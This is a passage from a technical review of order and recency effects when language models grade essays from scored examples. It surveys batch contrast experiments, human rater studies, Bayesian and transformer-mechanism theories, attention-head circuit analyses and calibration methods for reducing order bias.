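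The table shows how much the later passages' scores changed when the batch opened with excellent passages instead of irrelevant ones. The figures are averages over ten queries, calculated from the paper's results for each query.

| Model | 4 opening, 4 later passages | 4 opening, 8 later | 8 opening, 8 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.49 | −0.38 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4 | −0.59 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
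| Llama 2 13B | −0.39 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.39 | −0.02 | +0.05 |

The two GPT models scored passages lower after excellent ones in every set-up. Llama 2 70B did so only in the shortest batch, and in the longest it tended to score them slightly higher. The paper's abstract reports the contrast effect for every combination of model and batch, but the results for Llama 2 70B contradict this.

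The experiment never moved the opening passages to a later position, so it compares batches containing different passages rather than the same batch in different orders. Each model had also read every passage before scoring any of them, so it may have ranked the whole batch and spread its scores accordingly. In that case, putting the excellent passages last would have had much the same effect. For all four models, the contrast was weaker with eight later passages than with four. This could mean that the influence of the opening passages fades with distance, or that more middling passages dilute the comparison.

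Across these experiments, scores moved towards a number when it described the same text or a reference answer, and away from the scores of neighbouring passages when the model compared several. A visible score is therefore not enough to pull later scores towards it. When the model gave a passage a lower score in Chen and colleagues' batches, it had typically just written a run of high ones.

A few-shot prompt resembles the batch experiments in containing different texts, which invite comparison, and the planted-score experiments in containing scores from someone else, which set a standard. Yoshida's results for the January version of GPT-3.5 suggest that both effects can occur at once, because its scores moved towards the last example's grade and slightly away from the grades of the earlier ones. None of the batch or planted-score experiments separates the effect of the most recent item from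 that of earlier ones, so they can't confirm or rule out recency bias.

### Marking one after another

*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) compared the grades a model gave software engineering coursework in separate chats with those it gave in one long chat, in ascending or descending order. The grades in the long chats differed significantly from the independent ones. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when grades are identical, was 0.374 between the ascending and independent grades and 0.532 between the two long chats. Both figures were lower than the agreement between repeated attempts by the same model, so ordinary randomness is unlikely to explain the differences.

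This shows that the grades depended on the history, but not whether each one depended on the grade just before it. The Austrian feedback turns also built up a history, but it included the examiner's corrections as well as the model's guesses.

Human markers provide better evidence on sequences, because exam boards record the order in which they mark. In the Chinese exam with 88 raters, Zhao and colleagues compared essays that followed different runs of scores from the same rater. They adjusted for each student's results on the rest of the English test. A computer had distributed the essays at random, so a run of high scores did not mean that the rater had reached a strong class.

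On a 20-point scale, an essay got 1.79 points more when all nine previous scores were high than when none were, though nine high scores in a row were very rare. In a more common case, having four high scores among the previous nine instead of one added 0.59 points, or 13% of a standard deviation. Seven of the 88 raters showed no clear effect, while the most susceptible rater gave 4.5 points more after nine high scores than after none. Experienced raters were less affected, and raters whose marks more often needed a third opinion were more affected.

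Other human studies have found contrast instead. Besides the early experiments with students, Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people rated documents more highly after seeing irrelevant ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assimilation is more likely when the pieces of work are similar and the judges are confident but have little energy left for careful comparison. These conditions held in the exam, where tired, skilled raters read thousands of essays about the same series of pictures. But professional marking can also produce contrast, as a study of a medical licensing exam in the United States found using similar methods.

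The Chinese analysis pooled the previous nine scores, so it can't show whether the latest one counted most. Yigal Attali's earlier study of professional essay raters comes closer to answering that question. It found that the longer the gap between two essays, the less the first score influenced the second. That pattern would fit raters' memories fading or raters resting between essays. Neither has an obvious counterpart in a language model, which still has the earlier essays in its prompt and does not get tired.

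## Theory: why a prediction can depend on the order of the examples

Researchers have proposed several explanations for order effects in language models, which differ on which example should count most. Each can be compared with a grader whose scores don't depend on the order of the examples.

### The ideal: Bayes' rule ignores the order

A Bayesian grader starts with some beliefs about the marking standard, updates them with each graded example and then predicts the new grade. Let $\theta$ be the marking standard, $x_i$ the $i$-th example essay and $s_i$ its score. Then

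$$p(\theta \mid \text{examples}) \propto \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

$$p(s_{\text{new}} \mid x_{\text{new}}, \text{examples}) = \int p(s_{\text{new}} \mid x_{\text{new}}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{examples})\, d\theta$$

Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior, the grader's belief before seeing any examples. The first line multiplies it by the probability of each example's score under the standard $\theta$. The second line averages the predictions of all possible standards, giving more weight to standards that fit the examples better.

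The order of the examples doesn't affect the result because their probabilities are multiplied, and a product is the same in any order. Suppose the marking standard is equally likely to be strict or lenient. A strict marker would give essay A its 5 with probability 0.2 and essay B its 3 with probability 0.5. For a lenient marker, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. The products are 0.10 for the strict standard and 0.12 for the lenient one, so the lenient standard has a probability of 0.12/(0.10 + 0.12), or about 55%, whether A or B comes first.

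The converse also holds. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, cite de Finetti's theorem, which states that under mild conditions, any model that treats a sequence as exchangeable is equivalent to a Bayesian model of this kind. A model with an order effect can't be equivalent to such a model. However, the formula assumes that a single standard applies to all the examples.

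### A grader that favours the latest score

Imagine a hypothetical grader with a recency bias that ignores the new essay and averages the example scores, giving each example half the weight of the one after it. With three examples, the weights are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Scores in the order 5, 3, 1 then give a prediction of (5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 4)/7 = 15/7, or about 2.14.

| Order of the scores | Predicted grade |
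|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 2.14 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 2.43 |
| 5, 1, 3 | 2.71 |
| 1, 5, 3 | 3.29 |
| 3, 1, 5 | 3.57 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3.86 |
| Any order, equal weights | 3.00 |

Ending on the middle score reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the second-to-last score still outweighs the first.

This grader illustrates recency and is not fitted to data. Its recency effect is also stronger than Yoshida's results suggest. Putting the example scored 5 last, instead of the one scored 1, raises its prediction by 1.43 points on average. That is 36% of the gap between the two scores, compared with 19% for the most sensitive version of GPT-3.5.

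### Do language models meet the Bayesian standard?

Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. They give the example of a headache drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a language model makes up the other 50 results, those results add no information about the drug, so the model's prediction for the next patient should stay the same on average. If the average prediction drifts, the model is not treating the patients as exchangeable.

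Researchers gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models a series of observations, had the models continue it and compared the results with those of a Bayesian model. After 50 zeros and ones, most models passed this comparison when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed in some cases. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

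A model can pass this test and still have an order effect, although failing it rules out exact exchangeability. The halving grader would pass, because if it generated new scores centred on its current prediction, the high and low ones would cancel out on average and the prediction would not drift. The passes on short sequences are therefore weak evidence against recency, and shuffling the observations would have been a more direct test.

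*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) gives more support to the Bayesian view. In its experiments with biased coins, models updated their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The paper suggests that errors on harder tasks may come from poor priors rather than faulty updating.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction and measure how much these effects worsen log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right answer. Qwen2.5 7B answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, each with eight examples in 16 random orders. Averaging its probabilities over the 16 orders lowered the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. The probability of the right answer typically varied by 1.6 percentage points between orders.

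The order of the examples can change a grade even when it adds this little to the log loss. Suppose a 3 and a 4 are equally defensible for an essay. If one order gives the 4 a probability of 55% and another gives it 45%, the most probable grade changes from 4 to 3, yet averaging the two orders would lower the log loss by only 0.005.

### Causal masking as learning one example at a time

GPT-type models use a causal mask, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) compared this mask with a prefix mask, which lets all the examples draw on one another. They analysed a simplified transformer that performs linear regression, predicting each score as a weighted sum of an item's features.

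With enough layers, the prefix version finds the weights that best fit all the examples together, known as the least-squares solution. The causal version ends up with the weights produced by online gradient descent, a method that learns from one example at a time:

$$w_{j+1} = w_j + (y_{j+1} - w_j x_{j+1})\,\frac{x_{j+1}^{\top}}{\lVert x_{j+1} \rVert^2}$$

The weights after $j$ examples are $w_j$, and the next example has features $x_{j+1}$ and score $y_{j+1}$. The term in brackets is the error on that example, which the update removes completely. The final weights therefore fit the last example exactly but may no longer fit the earlier ones.

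Suppose each essay has two features, a constant 1 and a fault level. Essay A has a fault level of 0 and a score of 5, essay B has a fault level of 1 and a score of 1, and the new essay has a fault level of 0.5. All weights start at 0.

| Method | Weights after the first example | Final weights | Prediction for the new essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, A then B | (5, 0) | (3, −2) | 2.00 |
| Online, B then A | (0.5, 0.5) | (5, 0.5) | 5.25 |
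| Least squares, either order | | (5, −4) | 3.00 |

The new essay is halfway between the examples, and least squares gives it a 3. The online method predicts a score close to the last example's, and in one order its prediction is above the top of the scale.

The size of each correction causes the problem. A running average moves a tenth of the way towards the tenth score and a hundredth of the way towards the hundredth, which gives every score equal weight. The corrections here never shrink like this, so later examples can keep overwriting the effect of earlier ones. How much they overwrite depends on how much the examples' features overlap, and essays on the same question overlap a lot. If two examples have no features in common, correcting the error on one doesn't affect the other, and their order makes no difference.

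The proof depends on specially chosen model weights and on leaving out softmax, the step that turns raw attention scores into shares. Ding and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with softmax, and the prefix mask still did better. On linear regression, its average squared error was 0.0025, compared with 0.016 for the causal mask. On a general-knowledge test with five examples per prompt, their largest language model got 39.5% right with the prefix mask and 30.5% with the causal mask. These experiments compared masks and didn't reorder the examples, so they don't show that the last example counted most.

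### Position bias from stacked layers

A causal mask can also favour the start of the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a network made only of attention layers, influence concentrates on the first token as layers are added. The first token affects the output both directly and through every later token that attends to it.

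A three-token prompt is enough to show why order can matter. The tokens stand for the first example, the second example and the cue "Score:", after which the model answers. Each token draws equally on itself and every token before it. The table gives each token's share of the influence on the answer.

| Network | First example | Second example | Answer cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
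| Two attention layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

By the second layer, half of the second example's content and a third of the cue's come from the first example. The first example's share is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.61.

The last row adds residual connections, which carry each token's content past a layer and add it to the layer's output. Half of each token's content is assumed to bypass the layer this way. The influence then has a U shape, high at both ends and lower in the middle.

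Wu and colleagues' theory implies that in very deep networks, influence collapses onto the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, used residual connections to explain why this doesn't happen in real models. They compared predicted and measured influence in 30 model-dataset pairs. Including residual connections, with their strength measured separately in each layer, cut the average mismatch from 0.62 to 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found that influence is U-shaped, higher at the start and end than in the middle, even in untrained models, so this pattern doesn't have to be learned.

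The peak at the end of this U shape belongs to the very last token, which is usually an answer cue or part of the new essay, so it doesn't mean that later graded examples have more influence. In the table, the first example still outweighs the second. Chowdhury's formula also shows, at greater depths, that influence falls steadily from the start of the prompt, apart from the final token. The untrained architecture therefore favours the first example, the opposite of what Yoshida found in GPT-3.5.

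Training can change this. Chowdhury found that in a trained model the peak spreads backwards from the final token, which might give the last example extra influence. This extra influence seems more likely in prompts like Yoshida's, which put the examples near the end. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) adds that residual connections favour the end of a prompt only when the model's output stage or the task already favours it.

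### Position encodings

Most transformers also have position encodings, signals that indicate where each token is. Some of these weaken attention as distance grows, which favours recent text within each layer. Stacking layers works against this by adding indirect routes from earlier tokens. For one simple encoding, Wu and colleagues estimate that influence peaks at a distance of

$$x^{*} = \frac{t}{e^{m} - 1}$$

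tokens, where $t$ is the number of layers and $m$ is the strength of the decay. With 24 layers, the peak is about 230 tokens back when $m$ is 0.1 and 37 tokens back when $m$ is 0.5. The first distance could fall within the last graded essay or, if the new essay is long, within the new essay. Rotary encoding, which many current models use, has a much gentler decay.

Chlon and colleagues tested the role of position encodings by having Qwen2.5 7B predict the next item in a shuffled series. They restarted the position numbers at each example so that the encoding no longer showed which example came first. This cut the variance between orders by a factor of about 21, and the typical spread by a factor of about 4.6. Position encodings therefore accounted for most of the order effect in this task. The causal mask was still in place and could account for some of the rest.

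They also trained small transformers without position encodings, found almost no order effect, and concluded that the encoding causes the effect rather than the architecture. That conclusion goes too far, because the way these models pooled their tokens ignores order when there is no encoding. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a causal mask without an encoding produced a bias towards the first position.

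### A learned preference for nearby text

The most recent sentences of a document are usually the best guide to the next one, since topics change and pronouns tend to refer to something recent. A model trained to predict the next word could plausibly learn to give nearby text more weight, and then do the same with a list of graded essays.

Wu and colleagues showed that training data can create a position bias in small networks. The networks had to find the one item among eight that matched a query and give its label. When the match was always first or last during training, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends over the middle. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, they did not learn this preference. The experiment used artificial data, so it doesn't show how strong a preference ordinary text would create.

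A preference for recent examples is compatible with Bayes' rule. A grader who suspects that the standard changes over time should trust the latest example most. If someone has shuffled the examples, that suspicion is wrong, but the grader may still be applying Bayes' rule correctly.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, measured this kind of discounting. In their formula, an observation loses a fixed fraction of its weight each time a new one arrives. A discount factor of 1 means observations keep their full weight, and a factor of 0.5 gives the halving grader's weights. The best-fitting factor was below 1 for every model they tested from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and lower still for versions trained to follow instructions.

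However, each of their series had 100 observations, such as rolls of a loaded die, and after the 50th the die became biased towards a different face. Discounting old rolls was therefore partly the right response. A series with no change would show whether the models also discount old evidence when they have no reason to.

### Early examples that keep their influence

In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) found that early examples can be hard to override. They trained small transformers to predict the values of linear and quadratic functions from examples. At test time, each prompt began with up to 20 examples of one kind of function and then switched to the other, and the model had to predict a value of the second function.

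More misleading examples at the start led to larger errors. Additional examples of the second function reduced the errors, but each helped less than the one before. Without misleading examples, more than two quadratic examples brought the error almost to zero. The halving grader would recover much faster, because after ten new examples, all the earlier ones together would have less than 0.1% of the weight.

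Training may explain some of this persistence. No training sequence contained a switch, so the models could have learned to treat all the examples in a prompt as coming from one function, and therefore to give the early examples full weight. Training order also mattered. When a prompt switched to quadratic examples, models trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest, while models trained on a random mixture recovered least.

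Rød and colleagues never compared the same examples in two orders, so their results show that early examples have a lasting effect, but not that they outweigh later ones. They also caution against applying the figures to large language models.

### Which accounts predict recency

| Account | Main assumptions | Prediction for graded examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian grader with a fixed standard | Examples are exchangeable | No order effect |
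| Failure of exact exchangeability | None about the cause | Instability, with no set direction |
| Online learning under a causal mask | Linear attention, linear regression, many layers | Recency, if the examples overlap |
| Stacked causal attention | No residual connections | Primacy (most weight on the first example) |
| Causal attention with residual connections | Equal attention to all visible tokens, no training | Primacy, with a separate peak at the final token |
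| Distance-based position encodings | Attention weakens with distance | Recency in each layer, which depth can offset |
| Learned discounting | The model expects recent text to be more relevant | Recency |

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same model, and their relative strength would depend on the model's depth, position encoding and training. This might explain why Lu and colleagues found that a good order for one model was often bad for another, and why Yoshida found a clear recency effect in GPT-3.5 but almost none in GPT-4.

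The accounts based on position also don't specify the direction of the bias. They describe how much a token influences the output, but a strong influence from the last essay could move a score away from that essay's grade (contrast) as easily as towards it (assimilation). The online-learning account does specify a direction, because it describes how the model uses the examples' grades.

Experiments on grading prompts could help distinguish these explanations. If distance causes the recency effect, a page of neutral text between the last example and the new essay should weaken it. On Ding and colleagues' account, that text should change little, because text without a score gives the model nothing new to fit, but the effect should weaken when the examples have less in common. If the model predicts as though the grading standard drifts, stating in the prompt that the examples are in random order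 might weaken the effect.

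## Evidence from inside the model: heads that favour and oppose the latest label

Researchers can look inside a model with public weights for the parts that produce an order effect. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, did this for three small models that label a new sentence after reading labelled examples. They found one group of components that reads more from later examples and another that opposes the most recent label. How strongly the model favours the last label depends on the balance between the two groups.

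### Attention heads, margins and knockouts

Most of the prompts list six or twelve short texts, each followed by an arrow and a label, and end with a new text and an arrow. The labels are arbitrary; complaints might be labelled "bar" and compliments "foo". The model can therefore infer the right label only from the examples. The main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 4 billion parameters. A base model has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

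Qwen3-4B processes the prompt in 36 layers, each with 32 attention heads. An attention head brings information from earlier positions in the prompt to the current one:

1. The head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position so far. Both are lists of numbers.
2. It scores how well each key matches the query. A higher score gives that position a larger share of the head's attention, and the shares add up to 1.
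3. It copies information, called the value, from each position in proportion to its share.

Gao and Gao measure the model's answer by its margin, the natural logarithm of the right label's probability minus the natural logarithm of the wrong label's, in units called nats. At a margin of 0 the two labels are equally probable, at 1 nat the right label is 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one, and at 2 nats 7.4 times.

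A knockout tests what a head contributes by replacing its output with the average of that output over many prompts, so that it no longer depends on the current prompt. Each knockout is compared with knocking out the same number of random heads from the same layers, and is tested on prompts that were not used to choose the heads.

### From the examples to the answer

The model stores information about each example at its label. By the middle layers, its internal state at the label "bar" represents both the label and the class of the preceding sentence, such as "complaint". About twenty heads copy the class to that position.

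Two experiments separate these two pieces of information. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reverses the right answer, and in Qwen the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 account for 86% of the effect. Replacing one complaint with a compliment but keeping the label lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, mainly through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

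About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels of those that match. Gao and Gao call them readers. Knocking out twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while knocking out twenty random heads raised it by 0.02.

In Qwen, the readers work well only if some label has already appeared twice. The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. When no label repeats, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and don't copy any label.

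### Readers favour late examples, and brakes oppose the last label

The readers' match scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so the last example gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an equally good match at the start. Belonging to the right class raises an example's score in a single reader by 0.2 to 0.4 nats, which multiplies its attention by 1.2 to 1.5, so an example's position can affect that reader's attention more than its class does.

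Another 24 heads, in layers 22 to 34, lower the probability of the latest label. Gao and Gao call them brakes. Knocking them out raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while knocking out 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats. Without the brakes, the model favoured whichever label came last.

The brakes probably hold back whatever label the readers are copying, as well as the last label, so the 1.39 nats does not measure the size of a hidden recency bias. If the brakes only took 1 nat away from the last label, knocking them out would raise the margin by 1 nat when that label is right and lower it by 1 nat when it is wrong. The average over a balanced set of prompts would stay the same, but it rose sharply. Gao and Gao compare the brakes to heads that earlier research had found suppressing copied words.

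The heads that favour the latest label and those that oppose it balance on average, but not on each prompt. Shuffling the twelve examples left the average margin unchanged but moved it by more than a nat on half of the prompts. If "foo" and "bar" are the only possible answers, moving the margin from −0.5 to +0.5 nats raises the probability of the right label from 38% to 62% and changes the answer.

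### Six examples and twelve

The balance changes with the number of examples. With six, Gao and Gao attribute all of the model's tendency to resist the latest label to the brakes. With twelve, they describe the brakes as offsetting the readers' pull towards the end and keeping the model neutral. In their summary of the results, they report that the order effect changes sign between the two lengths in both Qwen and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. That suggests a lean away from the last label with six examples and a slight lean towards it with twelve, which isn't quite the neutrality they describe. Their list of measured effects doesn't give the size of the lean at either length.

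They also tried to strengthen the brakes by briefly fine-tuning Qwen on prompts with many examples, where a recency bias would reduce accuracy. The brakes barely differed from those in a copy trained on prompts with few examples. Disabling them raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the many-example copy and 1.44 nats in the few-example copy. But the loss from disabling the readers roughly tripled in both copies. Training can evidently change one group without changing the other, so a model update could unintentionally shift the balance between them.

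### Llama, SmolLM3 and other sizes of Qwen

The same two groups appear in Llama 3.2 3B but are harder to find. Knocking out any one of the 288 heads in its upper layers changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, but knocking out whole groups had large effects.

| Model and number of examples | 24 brakes knocked out | 24 random heads | 20 readers knocked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 12 examples | +1.39 | +0.22 | −0.74 |
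| Llama 3.2 3B, 12 examples | +1.90 | +0.12 | −0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 6 examples | +0.57 | +0.16 | −0.06 |

With six examples, the effect of Llama's readers was too small to distinguish from zero. Gao and Gao did not test whether Llama's order effect changes sign, so the Llama results confirm that opposing groups exist but not that they cancel out a recency bias. Gao and Gao did test order in SmolLM3, where three heads account for most of the effect.

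They also knocked out heads one at a time in four sizes of Qwen3 and added up the effects. The last column below is calculated from their totals.

| Parameters | Total effect of readers | Total effect of brakes | Brakes as a share of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −2.08 | +0.82 | 39% |
| 1.7 billion | −2.60 | +1.21 | 47% |
| 4 billion | −4.69 | +3.76 | 80% |
| 8 billion | −5.94 | +3.27 | 55% |

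These totals measure how much each group of heads affects the right answer, not how much it favours or opposes the last label, so they can't predict which model size has the most recency bias. They do show that the relative strength of the two groups varies between models and doesn't rise steadily with size.

Graders normally use models trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, the heads identified in the base model were still mainly responsible for following the examples, but other heads counteracted them more strongly than in the base model. The order experiments used base models, so it is unclear whether this stronger counteraction changes the effect of the last example.

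### Position and the match between the new text and the labels

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, had already traced recency to the way heads match the new text with the labels. They gave Llama-7B and GPT-J, two older open models, four sentences labelled "foo" or "bar", and identified six heads in each model that promote "foo" and six that promote "bar". Disabling the heads that promote the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

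Yu and Ananiadou then moved the two "foo" examples from the end of the list to the start. The "foo" heads paid less attention to the "foo" labels, and the "bar" heads paid more attention to the "bar" labels, which now came last. Part of a head's match score depends on the label's position rather than on the text it follows. When they removed the positional part from the 12 heads, attention moved from the later labels to the earlier ones.

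This reduced the order effect but left most of it in place. Across four orders, the standard deviation of accuracy fell by about 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J, although the spread in attention fell by nearly 40% in both. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that the remaining effect arises in earlier layers, where position affects how much the model gathers from each example. Chlon and colleagues got a much larger reduction by changing the position numbers throughout the model. The result may also have been modest because correcting the heads that favour late labels would leave in place any heads that oppose them.

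In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same preference for later examples on tasks such as naming a country's capital, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They compared the normal model with a version in which information could not pass between examples. With three examples, the preference for later ones dominated in both versions. With ten, letting information pass between examples moved the centre of attention about half a place towards the start. The number of examples therefore also affects how strongly the reader heads favour later ones.

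An example's content can also outweigh its position. In some of the prompts, most examples fitted two tasks. The pair "let, let", for instance, could show a verb and its past tense or a copied word. In one test, only three of the ten examples made the task clear, and they got 61% of the attention that went to the examples.

Position also affects how much damage a wrong example does. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted one example in prompts where the model had to work out a rule, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, depending in part on the corrupted example's position. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, it followed the corrupted example's rule 81% of the time. Jiao and colleagues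 traced the effect of position to heads in the early and middle layers, and the failure to settle on the rule most examples followed to heads in the late layers. A misgraded essay might likewise do more harm in some positions than in others.

### Irrelevant numbers and early layers

A stray number in the prompt may influence the answer at an earlier stage. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. To see where the number acts inside Llama 3.1 8B, they added noise to the important words in the prompt and restored the model's original internal state at one position and layer at a time. Restoring the state at the number brought back some of the original answer only before the middle layers, so they concluded that anchoring is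 a shallow effect.

This evidence is thin. It comes from ten questions, drawn from those that had already shown anchoring. The method also shows only the layer at which the number's own position stops mattering. The information may have been copied to other positions by the middle layers, and the decision could still happen much later. Gao and Gao saw a similar pattern in Llama, where the class stored at a label mattered in the middle layers but hardly at all in the last ones, because the relevant information had already been copied elsewhere.

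In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the connections between model components on 100 questions. Each prompt began with an irrelevant sentence about the number on a slot machine, and the model chose from nine possible answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the connections that mattered most were in the earlier layers, which partly agrees with Huang and colleagues. In Qwen2.5 7B, they were in the middle and late layers, so anchoring is not shallow in every model.

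Owusu and colleagues also found that low and high numbers used largely the same connections within a model. The connections transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In one comparison, a small set of connections chosen in base Qwen recovered 92% of the anchoring effect there, while a set of the same size chosen in the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. So a correction developed on a base model could easily fail on the version that people use for grading.

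### From two labels to a scale of grades

If scoring works in a similar way, recency bias is the net effect of heads that favour the last example's grade and heads that oppose it. Suppose the favouring heads raise that grade by 0.8 nats relative to the alternatives. If the opposing heads lower it by 0.5 nats, a recency bias remains, but if they lower it by 1.1 nats, the model avoids the last grade. The size and direction of the bias could then vary with the model and the number of examples. This is an inference, because Gao and Gao studied two arbitrary labels and short texts, mostly in base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, rather than ordered grades and long essays.

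The idea fits some of the results on scoring. If the heads that favour the latest label and those that oppose it cancel out on average, that could explain why Yoshida found almost no average pull towards the last grade in GPT-4, even if individual essays' scores still depended on it. If the opposing heads are stronger, that might also help explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave lower scores after a run of high ones in Chen and colleagues' batches. But both results have simpler explanations, and outside researchers can't check whether these models contain such heads because their weights are not public.

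On a graded scale, a model could avoid repeating the last grade and still give one close to it, because the probability that a brake takes from the last grade can go to a neighbouring grade. With only two labels, it all goes to the other label. Suppose a model gives grades 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the last example has a 5. A brake of 1 nat against the 5 changes these to about 37%, 49% and 14%. The average falls from 4.0 to about 3.8, but the most probable grade is still 4.

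Grades also have meanings, unlike "foo" and "bar". When Gao and Gao used meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", nearly half of Qwen's margin came from the words' meanings, and this part did not depend on the readers. A model already associates a 5 with good work, so the examples may influence it less than they do with arbitrary labels.

Another reason for doubt is that the readers need a repeated label. Three essays scored 5, 3 and 1 have no score in common, so in Qwen the readers would be largely inactive, although the rubric usually mentions the same numbers, which might be enough to reactivate them. The readers also need a class that the model already represents internally. Qwen never learned to sort words by their third letter, however many examples it saw. If a model does not clearly distinguish internally between an essay worth a 3 and one worth a 4, its readers would have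 little to match, and position might matter more.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) used head knockouts and related methods on two models trained to rate summaries, and found that the models form the final rating in different ways. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) changed the internal states of LLM judges along particular directions. This produced biased scores for normal inputs and restored normal scores for biased ones, while random changes of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect. Researchers could use the same methods to test whether some heads favour the latest label in grading and others oppose it. They could give an open model the same scored essays in two orders, knock out each group of heads in turn, and measure how far the grades move towards the last score.

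## Trials of methods that reduce order effects

Researchers have tried five ways of reducing order effects, mostly on classification or multiple-choice questions. Only the last method in the table was tested on essay scores, and that trial did not vary the order of any examples.

| Method | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating with an empty input | The probability of each grade | Access to those probabilities |
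| Choosing a good order | The prompt | Many trial runs, usually on human-graded essays |
| Averaging over several orders | The number of runs | Several runs for every essay |
| Making the model ignore order | The model's attention, position numbers or weights | A model with public weights |
| Correcting the finished scores | The scores | Human-graded essays, perhaps 30 to 100 |

### Calibrating with an empty input

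Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration measures a prompt's bias by replacing the text to be classified with one that has no content, such as "N/A". In one test, the prompt contained a negative film review, a positive one and then "N/A". GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%, compared with the 50% expected without bias.

The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

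$$q_g = \frac{p_g \,/\, p_g^{\text{empty}}}{\sum_k p_k \,/\, p_k^{\text{empty}}}$$

Here $p_g$ is the model's probability for grade $g$ and $q_g$ is the corrected one. An invented case shows how much this can change:

| Grade | Empty essay | Real essay | Real divided by empty | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 22% |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| High | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 52% |

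The model originally gave the essay a low grade. But a high grade was twice as probable for the real essay as for the empty one, so the corrected grade was high.

Dividing each grade's probability for a real essay by its probability for an empty essay can cancel recency bias, because both essays follow the same examples in the same order. If the last example multiplies the probability of its own grade by the same factor for both essays, the division removes that factor. Each new order of examples needs a new measurement with the empty essay, but this takes only a few runs, no matter how many essays are scored.

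Zhao and colleagues averaged results over three empty inputs and tested the method on five random sets of examples. With four examples per prompt, the small GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews rose from 59.1% to 79.9%, and the standard deviation across the sets fell from 10.2 points to 7.8. When the largest GPT-3 model sorted news stories, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 85.9% and the standard deviation fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. But when the small model classified questions by type, the standard deviation grew from 11.5 points to 13.2, although accuracy improved. These standard deviations reflect both the order and the choice of examples. When Lu and colleagues varied only the order, large differences remained after calibration.

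Essays raise a further problem because an empty essay isn't neutral and should get a low grade. The 0.6 in the table could therefore be a sound judgement rather than a bias, and dividing by it would then raise the grade of every essay that isn't blank. The choice of empty input affected accuracy even for film reviews. With one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the empty input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man."

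Calibration is also hard to apply when the model explains its reasoning before giving a score. The score's probability then depends on the explanation, and the explanation for an empty essay would be quite different from one for a real essay.

*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) compared several corrections on newer models. The table shows accuracy on 300 true-or-false questions about duplicates in lists of random strings.

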